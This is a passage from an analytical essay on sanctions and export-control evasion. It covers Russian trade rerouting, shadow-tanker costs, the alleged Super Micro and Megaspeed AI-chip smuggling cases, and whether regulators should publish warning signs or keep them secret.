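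The real proportion was similar. In *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the abnormal increase in EU exports to these countries was goods that disappeared on the way. Customs figures also disagree for innocent reasons, as two countries may value a shipment differently or record it in different months, but this was true before 2022 too. Comparing the figures reveals only the goods that vanish. When traders import goods properly into Kazakhstan and then sell them to Russia, the records match at the first border, and investigators have to find these traders by other means.

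Customs officers also rely on product codes, and Javorcik (2023) found signs that some exporters adapted to them. Trade rose in goods that closely resembled sanctioned ones. For instance, industrial X-ray machines were under sanctions but dental ones were not, so an exporter could label an industrial machine as a dental one. Such mislabelling differs from Iran's purchases just below the nuclear limits, where the goods really were weaker. The increase may also include honest sales of permitted substitutes, which could be told apart from mislabelled goods only by opening the crates.

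The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan published a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia needs for weapons, from capacitors and ball bearings to machine tools. Exporters are expected to take particular care when a customer in a third country orders these goods. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*, a second-hand account of a research report, describes rising shipments of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia in 2025. If that is right, the list had not stopped this trade. But the list also helped investigators choose which of thousands of product codes to compare between customs services.

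Payments also moved to other channels. Fernández-Villaverde lists Chinese and Russian alternatives to the Western payment networks, longer chains of intermediary banks, and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). He gives no figures for how much money each carries. This matters to monitors because a bank can look for red flags only in payments that pass through it.

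### What evasion costs the evader

Avoiding a warning sign may still cost evaders money. OFAC reports that Iran usually moves a cargo between ships three to five times to hide its origin, takes less efficient routes and sells at a discount. Each transfer occupies two ships, and repeated transfers create a new warning sign because they make little commercial sense.

Russia's costs are easier to see in prices. For most of 2022 and early 2023, Urals crude, which Russia exports from its western ports, sold for $20 to $35 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, a loss of $20 million to $35 million on a million-barrel cargo. Crude from Russia's Pacific ports, which are close to Chinese buyers, sold at a discount of only $5 to $15 a barrel from mid-2022. The gap suggests that distance and the loss of European customers explain much of the Urals discount. Several studies that Fernández-Villaverde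 and colleagues cite attribute the Urals discount to the embargo and the longer journeys that followed. It therefore measures the cost of the sanctions as a whole, and the part due to avoiding detection is unknown.

Sanctions also reduced oil supply, but with a delay. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimated from monthly data that recorded exports fell at once after an unexpected new oil sanction and stayed lower for up to a year. For about six months, extra shipments on dark tankers largely made up the difference and the oil price hardly moved. Then the dark shipments fell sharply and the price rose. The estimate depends on their count of dark cargoes, which has the weaknesses described above, but it suggests that hidden shipping could replace lost exports for months rather than indefinitely.

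The evidence on cost is thinner for manufactured goods. Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia* summarises an early version of the customs research by economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. They found a sharp drop in direct Western exports to Russia but only limited rerouting, so most of the lost trade had not been rerouted through Russia's neighbours at that stage. Goods from other countries, including China, may have replaced some of it.

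These costs tend to fall with time. Fernández-Villaverde observes that the discount on Russian crude narrowed as evaders gained experience, and that ships which once carried Iranian oil now carry Russian oil. Once someone has paid to buy an old tanker, set up a shell company and find a cooperative insurer, a second sanctioned country can use them for much less.

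## Which warning signs failed in the AI chip smuggling cases?

A permitted buyer usually orders smuggled AI chips and a forbidden one receives them, as with the machinery that left Europe for Kyrgyzstan and never arrived. The seller deals only with the permitted buyer, so BIS guidance of 13 May 2025 tells sellers what to look for in that buyer. In several criminal cases, buyers and some of a seller's own staff allegedly got past such checks.

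### Eleven red flags and the cost of faking them

BIS wrote the list in response to smuggling schemes it had already found. The eleven red flags test five things about a customer.

| What the flags test | Number of flags | What should worry a seller | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase history | 2 | No advanced chips bought before October 2022, or a sharp increase since then | High for a new firm, low if an established firm places the order |
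| Address | 4 | A home, a virtual office, an address shared with a blacklisted firm, or a country that needs a licence | Low |
| Ownership and users | 2 | An unknown parent company or delivery site, or a cloud provider that cannot rule out Chinese users | Low where a signed statement is enough |
| Line of business | 2 | Little online presence, or a recipient such as a freight forwarder with no use for the chips | Low |
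| Data-centre capacity | 1 | No assurance of enough power, cooling and space | Low on paper, very high in reality |

BIS gives no costs. The last column is a judgement about what a buyer would have to produce to satisfy a seller.

The two flags based on purchase history barely help sellers identify smugglers, because they raise so many false alarms. One flags buyers who started buying AI chips after October 2022, and the other flags buyers whose purchases rose sharply after that date. Demand has multiplied since 2022, so an honest buyer usually triggers one or the other. The flags seem hard to evade, since no firm can go back and buy chips before October 2022, but that doesn't reduce the false alarms. The size and speed of an increase can still be informative.

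The flags for addresses and line of business mostly catch careless buyers, since a respectable office costs little compared with an order worth millions. Some buyers may not have needed even a respectable office. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say two men used a fake property company as a front to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. A property company has little use for hundreds of AI chips, so a seller who knew the buyer's trade could have seen the mismatch. Investigators stopped two other alleged attempts in the same case.

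BIS relies largely on signed statements for information about ownership and users. A cloud provider, for example, should affirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China. A false statement is easy to sign, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter someone American courts cannot reach. BIS adds that a customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag, but this exposes only customers unwilling to lie in writing.

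Capacity is the hardest item to fake, because servers need electricity, cooling and floor space. However, the flag applies only to a data centre that does not or cannot affirm that it has them, so a written assurance clears it. BIS calls site visits by the supplier or an independent certified auditor a best practice, so suppliers can decide whether to arrange them. BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because they could train AI models for Chinese companies.

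### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and Chang is a fugitive, so what follows is the prosecutors' account.

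According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants steered about $2.5 billion of servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. False records presented that company as the end user, but most of the servers allegedly went on to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

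Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

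In August 2025 Super Micro audited the buyer's stock. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a post-shipment check, a visit by the Commerce Department to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. That visit took place in December 2025, according to a reading of the indictment.

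The warning sign about the buyer's capacity to run the chips should have been decisive. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips. Each chip draws roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server. Running them all would take more than 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. Prosecutors say that the buyer could neither use nor store what it was ordering. False leases could hide this only if whoever checked the documents didn't also inspect the buildings.

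The site visit had a similar weakness. The buyer claimed to be storing the servers, so an auditor would expect to see machines in a warehouse, and a replica could pass for one. Asking to switch it on would reveal that it was fake.

Staging also cost little compared with what the smugglers stood to gain. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would mean a gross gain of at least $1.25 billion on $2.5 billion of servers. If there were 3,000 replicas at $5,000 each (both figures are invented), they would have cost $15 million, or about 1% of that gain. Reusing the replicas made the second visit cheaper to fake.

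If the allegations are right, rising orders worked as a warning sign, and the failure came afterwards, when people who gained from the sales could influence the review. Health officials in Rajasthan weakened a working indicator in much the same way when they accepted the nurses' excuses.

### What exposed the scheme

The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS ordered a freeze on all shipments to the buyer within days of the audit, and that the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment. The defendants had staged the audit to look clean, so BIS probably had other information.

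The freeze also complicates Liang's (2026) claim, in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, that the schemes had deceived both the federal authorities and Super Micro's compliance team. If BIS had stopped shipments by the end of August, officials already doubted the buyer when they visited in December, and may have known or suspected that the servers were gone.

Some of the strongest evidence came from surveillance cameras at the warehouse, which recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also cite the defendants' private messages. The defendants did not prepare either record for an inspector, so both are more informative than the leases or the end-user statements.

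Tracking freight might not have helped in the Super Micro case. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas proposes that approved logistics companies report to BIS any consignment that fails to arrive within a set time. That would catch goods that disappear in transit, but the Super Micro servers allegedly reached the declared buyer before leaving for China, so the delivery would have looked normal.

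### A customer that had already failed the checks

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, which accuses Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to send Nvidia-based servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). US law enforcement appears never to have officially linked Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, to smuggling allegations before (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of involvement. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful.

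Several checks had already flagged Megaspeed. The US government had been investigating possible diversion through the company since May 2024, according to Forlini (2026), *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June or July 2025, depending on the account. Huang told senators that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit. That refusal made the visit useful as a warning sign, although Huang also testified that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

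Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro hold redirected the orders instead of stopping them. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked him to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Around 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". If that message was about the rerouted order, the workaround took about a month. A check on the named customer cannot detect this kind of switch from one customer's name to another. The switch also did not depend on any published list, since Liaw learned of the obstacle from his own broker.

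Blacklisting by one company is also limited because Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell finished servers to firms like Megaspeed, so the chips can change hands several times after Nvidia's last sale. Huang blamed leakage from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Relying on sellers to do these checks also raises questions about their independence. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a Megaspeed executive from late 2024 to early 2026. Nvidia's general counsel blacklisted the company during that period, which suggests the relationship did not block the check, but the Senate Banking Committee has asked for all of Nvidia's records on Megaspeed.

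### Orders that the checks stopped

Gerut describes a case in which the alleged smugglers failed to get the servers they wanted. Prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy Nvidia-based servers for China through Thailand. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order failed because of one company's compliance controls, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

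Nvidia told CRN, for its article *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the outcome showed its due diligence working well. The outcome does show that the checks stop some smugglers, but nobody can work out what share from the failures alone. The paperwork was allegedly as false as in the Super Micro case, with faked end-user certificates. Unlike Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board, the three were outsiders to the companies they tried to buy from. The two cases suggest that inside help was decisive but cannot establish it.

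### Where the prosecutions stand

| Defendant | Alleged role | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Directed sales at Super Micro to front companies | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Helped from Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | Financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers | Fugitive, believed to be in China |
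| Zheng, Kelly and English | Tried to buy servers by way of Thailand | Charged in March 2026; in May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges |

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' central story more credible, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew.

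Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In August 2026 the company said a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Fortune (2026) noted that the company gave few details and that Taiwanese authorities had detained four of its employees for questioning a month earlier.

### How many chips got through?

The court cases cover only detected smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations, one from the export side and one from the Chinese market.

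The export-side calculation starts with allegations in indictments and news investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's staff had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on the missing 50,000, which Epoch AI treats as possibly diverted, though it allows for the chance that none of them reached China. Like the gap between European and Kyrgyz customs records, this one may have an innocent explanation, since some of the missing chips could have been in unopened boxes.

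The researchers then reduce the recorded total, because allegations can be false and some chips may not have reached China, and scale up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of all violations that are ever discovered. Suppose 150,000 of the recorded H100-equivalents reached China.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
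|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

These results are close to those of Epoch AI's full simulation of the export side, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median detection rate is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. No one has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments.

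Assuming a single detection rate is a strong assumption when two cases make up most of the record. At 25%, there would be three unrecorded chips for every recorded one, which would mean roughly six more schemes of similar size to these two, or very many small ones. Large schemes may well be easier to find. If investigators detect 80% of the volume in large schemes and 10% in small ones, the 150,000 chips in the example imply a total of about 320,000 instead of 600,000. The estimate also depends on the timing of a single investigation. The Super Micro indictment came a month before the estimate, and without it the record would have been half as large.

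The December charges suggest that the April record was incomplete. If Shao's order for more than 1,000 servers went through, and each server held the typical eight chips, it covered over 8,000 chips. The nominal buyer was a Japanese company that does not appear in Epoch AI's list of cases.

The second calculation starts with vendors inside China, where selling the chips is legal and journalists can find the vendors. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies a range of vendor numbers by annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

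Averaging the two calculations produced the final figure and narrowed the range. The narrower range is justified only if the two calculations do not go wrong for the same reasons, but they share some of their evidence. Agreement with outside estimates is also less reassuring than it looks, because the estimates are connected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the earliest outside estimate, for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk later built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took its vendor method from the think tank.

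### Traces in public records

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for smuggled chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts and through companies without credentials.

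Together these finds are worth about $15 million, or 0.6% of the sales alleged in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says the total is almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents named. This kind of search finds only traders who described their goods accurately, which is probably why it turned up small shipments and not billion-dollar ones.

Its third finding concerns Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg and the *New York Times* have reported that the company is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders could therefore investigate the ownership red flag. But a possible tie is far from proof of smuggling, and many honest Singaporean firms have Chinese investors.

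### Did publishing the list make a difference?

The alleged schemes began before BIS published its guidance on 13 May 2025, so the list of warning signs in it cannot have caused them. The indictment dates the Super Micro conspiracy from about October 2023 and the purchases from 2024. The $510 million surge was almost over when the guidance came out. The Florida shipments, the investigation of Megaspeed and Super Micro's hold on it also came earlier.

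Some smugglers apparently already knew the obvious signs. According to court records that Gerut describes, Zheng told Kelly in March 2024 to remove every mention of China from a draft sales pitch because it would attract the US government's attention. The red flags that BIS published in May 2025 supplemented its general guidance, which was already public, so the period before May 2025 is not a clean baseline for comparison.

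The replicas appeared in August and December 2025, after the list came out. By then the buyer had faced holds and audits, so it would have expected a visit even without reading that BIS recommended one. If the allegations are true, the case is good evidence that people can stage a scene for a check they expect. It provides almost no evidence on whether publishing the list made them better at it.

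Epoch AI estimates that total smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, the year the list came out. But the licence requirement for the H20 also dates from April 2025 and gave Chinese buyers a new reason to look for smuggled chips, so the increase does not show what effect the list had.

A proper before-and-after comparison would need far more cases, and newer ones, than prosecutors have brought. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said that most export investigations take years, so schemes that smugglers designed knowing what was on the list may not reach court before the end of the decade.

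## Should warning signs be kept secret?

It may take years to learn from smuggling cases whether BIS's list of red flags helped smugglers, and in the meantime agencies have to decide what to publish. A well-documented episode supports the argument for secrecy. The United States showed India what its satellites had seen and later failed to foresee India's nuclear tests.

### The photograph India saw

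In late 1995 American satellites detected activity at Pokhran, the desert site where India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. Declassified papers that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute, show analysts trying to make sense of trucks, crews, and cables that might lead to a test device. In December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one of the photographs to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test. The *New York Times* broke the story within days, and no test followed.

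On 11 and 13 May 1998 a new Indian government tested nuclear weapons at the same site, and American intelligence gave no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a briefing for Congress, describes how Indian officials avoided preparations that satellites would easily detect and told few people about the plan. Burr attributes the better concealment partly to what India had learned in 1995, while Best writes only that the American protest may have given India some insight.

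The director of the CIA asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to lead a review. Its report is still classified, but Jeremiah presented the main conclusions to journalists in June 1998. He thought the earlier disclosures had taught India something about what to hide, which had probably hurt the United States a little. But he also believed the disclosures had probably averted a test in 1995 or 1996, and that intelligence is only worth having if a government uses it. When asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, he said it was about equally both.

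Most of his criticism concerned the American side. India's new ruling party had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto, but analysts assumed it would drop the promise once in office, as they expected Western politicians to do. The agencies also took far more pictures than they could study, and Jeremiah said that much of the material ended up "on the cutting room floor". Diamond (1998), a reporter for the Associated Press, wrote that earlier images had shown nothing unusual, so no analyst of Indian imagery was on alert when the first clear signs appeared, hours before the test. Indian concealment and American inattention therefore probably reinforced each other.

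American intelligence had also missed India's 1974 test, two decades before Wisner showed the photograph. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, finds the official explanations for the two failures strikingly similar. The 1974 review attributed the failure to poor communication between agencies and the low priority of the target. Richelson also suggests that stopping a test in 1995 may have helped convince analysts that India would hold back again.

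Disclosure probably made concealment easier, but nobody can tell by how much. It is also unclear whether disclosure helped stop India's planned 1995 nuclear test. Richelson credits American pressure with stopping it, whereas Burr thinks the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, allowed preparations but never meant to carry out the test.

The case for secrecy was stronger at Pokhran than it is in most monitoring. A few government analysts were watching a single state. Nobody else needed to know the signs, and that state could learn a great deal from one photograph.

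### Watchers who have to be told

Private firms do most of the monitoring for money laundering and chip smuggling. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds to their work by requiring overseas data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. An agency can hardly give thousands of firms a list of warning signs and keep it from smugglers, who may own or work in some of those firms.

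Firms also have a claim to fair notice, the principle that people should be able to learn what the law requires before the state punishes them. Under US export rules, a seller can break the law by going ahead with a sale while "knowing" of a violation, which includes being aware that one is highly probable. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) told clients that BIS had probably published its May 2025 guidance to prepare for enforcement on that basis. Exporters can use the published warning signs to decide what to check, and careless ones can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know the signs. If BIS had kept the signs secret, it would have struggled to argue that a seller should have recognised them.

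Publication can also deter violations directly, as Lazear showed for inspectors who have too few checks to go round.

Outsiders can correct or improve an indicator only if they can see it. GAO could calculate what inflation had done to the $10,000 cash threshold because the threshold was public. Britain's Open-Source Centre used the published list of goods that Russia needs for weapons to search trade data, then set up a website naming firms that had shipped those goods to Russia. In July 2024 guidance, BIS (2024) urged exporters to check customers against that website.

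### Why firms that fear fines report too much

Firms that monitor others have their own interests. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that must report suspicious transactions to the government. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank's short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so investigators mostly learn only that the bank reported the transaction.

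Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. When the bank examines them all, 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones look suspicious. Examining a transaction costs $10, and reporting it costs another $50. If the bank fails to report a laundering transaction, the police still have a 5% chance of discovering it. Investigators can follow up 500 transactions, and they choose from the reports if there are any.

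| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering among reports | Launderers found in 500 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Examines nothing | 0 | – | 5 |
| $500,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 1,080 | 8.3% | 42 |
| $1 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

With the $20,000 fine, examining transactions costs the bank more than it would save in fines. With the $1 million fine, the bank reports even the 8,920 transactions that look innocent. Only ten of them are laundering, but the expected fine for leaving any one of the 8,920 unreported is about $56, more than the $50 cost of a report. The investigators then have twenty times as many reports as they can follow up and can't tell which transactions the bank suspected, so they do no better than if it had reported nothing.

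Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $10 fee is enough to stop the bank from reporting innocent-looking transactions, even with the $1 million fine. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate more, so the bank is more likely to be caught for each case it misses, and the same fine puts more pressure on it to report.

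The evidence for the model is mixed. In an earlier draft, Takáts (2006) showed that American fines and reports both rose steeply while prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999. But the Treasury's financial-crimes unit began fining firms for unfiled reports only in 2002, after prosecutions had started to fall. Other fines rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001, which fits the model better. The comparison also relies on rough estimates that laundering stayed constant.

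*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined Italian reporting as a whole from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks probably reported too many innocent customers. Both may be right, since an inspection can make one bank more careful while banks as a whole still file too many reports. The second paper also cites Dutch evidence that the number of reports fell and their quality improved, so over-reporting isn't inevitable.

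A published list probably makes things worse in one respect, although the model does not include such a list. A prosecutor can easily prove that a customer's file contained a listed red flag, but not that a clerk should have felt uneasy. A bank that fears fines will therefore report every match and has little reason to look for anything else. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues describe this box-ticking in the older European system, in which banks applied standard criteria and wrongly reported many customers.

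But withholding the criteria doesn't solve the problem either. According to Takáts, American officials deliberately left the word "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules and banks would have to keep learning. The growth in American reports happened under that vague standard. Italy's 2009 move from fixed criteria to banks' own judgement also does not seem to have reduced the number of false reports.

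### Telling some firms and not others

An agency can publish a rule but keep secret how it scores people against it. In the Nairobi phone experiment, people who knew what the app was trying to guess but not its formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. A customs service could publish which documents it examines but not how much weight it gives each one. This works only if the agency does the scoring itself, because a bank cannot apply weights it has never seen. People can also work out some of the weights from repeated decisions, and an honest trader who keeps getting a bad score cannot easily challenge it.

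BIS shows every exporter the general red flags and tells some firms more. Its 2024 guidance describes four ways it passes on information privately.

| BIS tool | What the firm learns | What BIS expects |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Names of foreign firms that may be diverting goods | Look for red flags in their orders and resolve any before selling |
| Project Guardian request | A buyer or product to look out for | Refuse or suspend the order and contact BIS |
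| Red-flag letter | An existing customer may have passed on goods illegally | Resolve the concern before selling more |
| "Is informed" letter | A particular sale needs a licence | Apply for a licence |

A firm that ignores a red-flag letter or a Project Guardian request risks a heavier penalty later, while one that helps BIS with a request earns credit even in an unrelated case. BIS can use the letters to name a suspect without warning every smuggler. But a suspect refused by one seller can go to another that received no letter, and the refusal may reveal that someone is suspicious. Some recipients also complain that the licence letters are unfair because their competitors do not always get one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

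A dispute over AI chips shows what can happen when one firm has clearer instructions than the rest of the market. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025 the government said it would not enforce a broader rule on chip exports, and some people in Washington believed that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could now buy freely. An Nvidia official said BIS had already told the company of the licence requirement by letter (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). BIS did not clarify the rule publicly until 31 May 2026.

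One anonymous person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) notes that officials dispute whether there was a gap. Even if the officials are right about the law, companies get poor notice of a requirement when one is told by letter and the others must work it out for themselves.

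Governments can brief firms before smugglers approach them. *Beyond Tracing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes investigators who found a foreign satellite-navigation chip in a Russian copy of an Iranian attack drone. They expected Russia to look for a replacement once the authorities knew how it had obtained the chip, so they worked with the manufacturer to estimate when Russia's stock would run out. CSIS proposes that governments identify likely substitutes after every such discovery and warn their makers what suspicious orders would look like. It gives no figures on how often such predictions have been correct. The value of a briefing also depends on who attends it. In a company like Super Micro, where prosecutors say a board member was working with the smugglers, the information might have gone first to someone involved in the smuggling.

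An agency can also keep publishing its list but replace part of it on a schedule. Suppose smugglers need six months to learn how to fake new signs. Signs replaced every year then work well for half the time, while signs replaced every six months always work but double honest firms' retraining costs. Each new sign has to be about as informative as the one it replaces, however, and an agency may run out of good ones. If it brings back an old sign, smugglers may still remember how to fake it.

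### What is the key in an inspection scheme?

Cryptographers faced the same choice in the nineteenth century. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as they did not have the key. Too many soldiers have to know the method for it to stay secret, and replacing it takes a long time, whereas a key can be short, known to few people, and changed overnight.

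By this standard, a list of red flags is a bad key because thousands of compliance staff know it and an agency needs months to change it. A satellite's schedule is little better. Some experts whom Diamond cites thought India knew when to hide from American satellites, and the United States could not replace its satellites after India learned about them.

A better secret to keep is the random choice of what to check next. An inspectorate can publish its method, the firms it covers and the chance of a visit, and keep secret only the date, the place and the items it will examine. Publishing the chance of a visit gives firms fair notice and can deter them, while keeping the choice secret stops them from preparing for a particular visit. The Rajasthan police did something similar when they moved their checkpoints among three roads on random days. After each visit, knowing the old choice no longer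 helps an evader, and the inspectorate can easily make a new one.

Suppose a warehouse should hold 5,000 servers, but the owner has replaced a fifth of them with replicas. If an inspector picks 20 at random and asks to see them running, the chance that all 20 are genuine is about 1%. If the owner knows beforehand which 20 the inspector will pick, he can make sure they are all genuine. Random checks are less likely to catch a small diversion. If only 1% of the servers are replicas, a random check of 20 will miss them about four times in five.

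Inspectors also have far fewer possible choices than cryptographers have keys. A smuggler with two warehouses can guess which one an inspector will visit and be right half the time, though a wrong guess may get him caught. If the buyer or the host government has to agree to the date, the inspectorate has to reveal part of its plan in advance. The inspector also has to be honest. Prosecutors say a Super Micro manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who could have let the smugglers choose which servers to show.

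## What makes a warning sign hard to fake?

Picking 20 servers at random helps an inspector only if a replica server would fail the test. An authority that has to publish its warning signs should therefore prefer those that are expensive to fake.

No study has compared what it costs to fake different warning signs, so the order in this table is a judgement based on cases involving tankers, customs records and smuggled chips.

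| Evidence | What a faker has to do | Cost of the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Sign it | Almost nothing |
| Company record | Invent entries that agree with one another and with other people's records | Low, but rising with each outsider who holds a matching record |
| Photograph | Stage the scene, or learn when the camera will pass | Low if the watched person supplies the picture, higher if the inspector takes it |
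| Physical visit | Make a whole site look right on the day | Moderate with notice, high without |
| Physical by-product, such as heat, power use or trace material | Stop the activity, hide its output or produce the same output another way | Often close to the cost of the real activity |

By-products are the hardest warning signs to fake because the activity itself produces them. A reactor cannot run without giving off heat, and a refinery can recognise Iranian crude by its chemistry, regardless of the origin listed on its certificate.

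It's usually easier to imitate a by-product than to hide one. For example, if a monitor reads a factory's electricity meter, the firm can make the factory look busy when it is idle by running heaters. If a busy factory would use 5 megawatts and electricity costs $0.10 a kilowatt-hour, the heaters would cost about $4.4 million a year to run. That would deter a firm that gains $1 million from the pretence, but not one that gains $100 million.

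### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspection is the best-documented example of a switch from evidence that is easy to fake to evidence that is hard to fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. In these checks, called safeguards, each country declares its material and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

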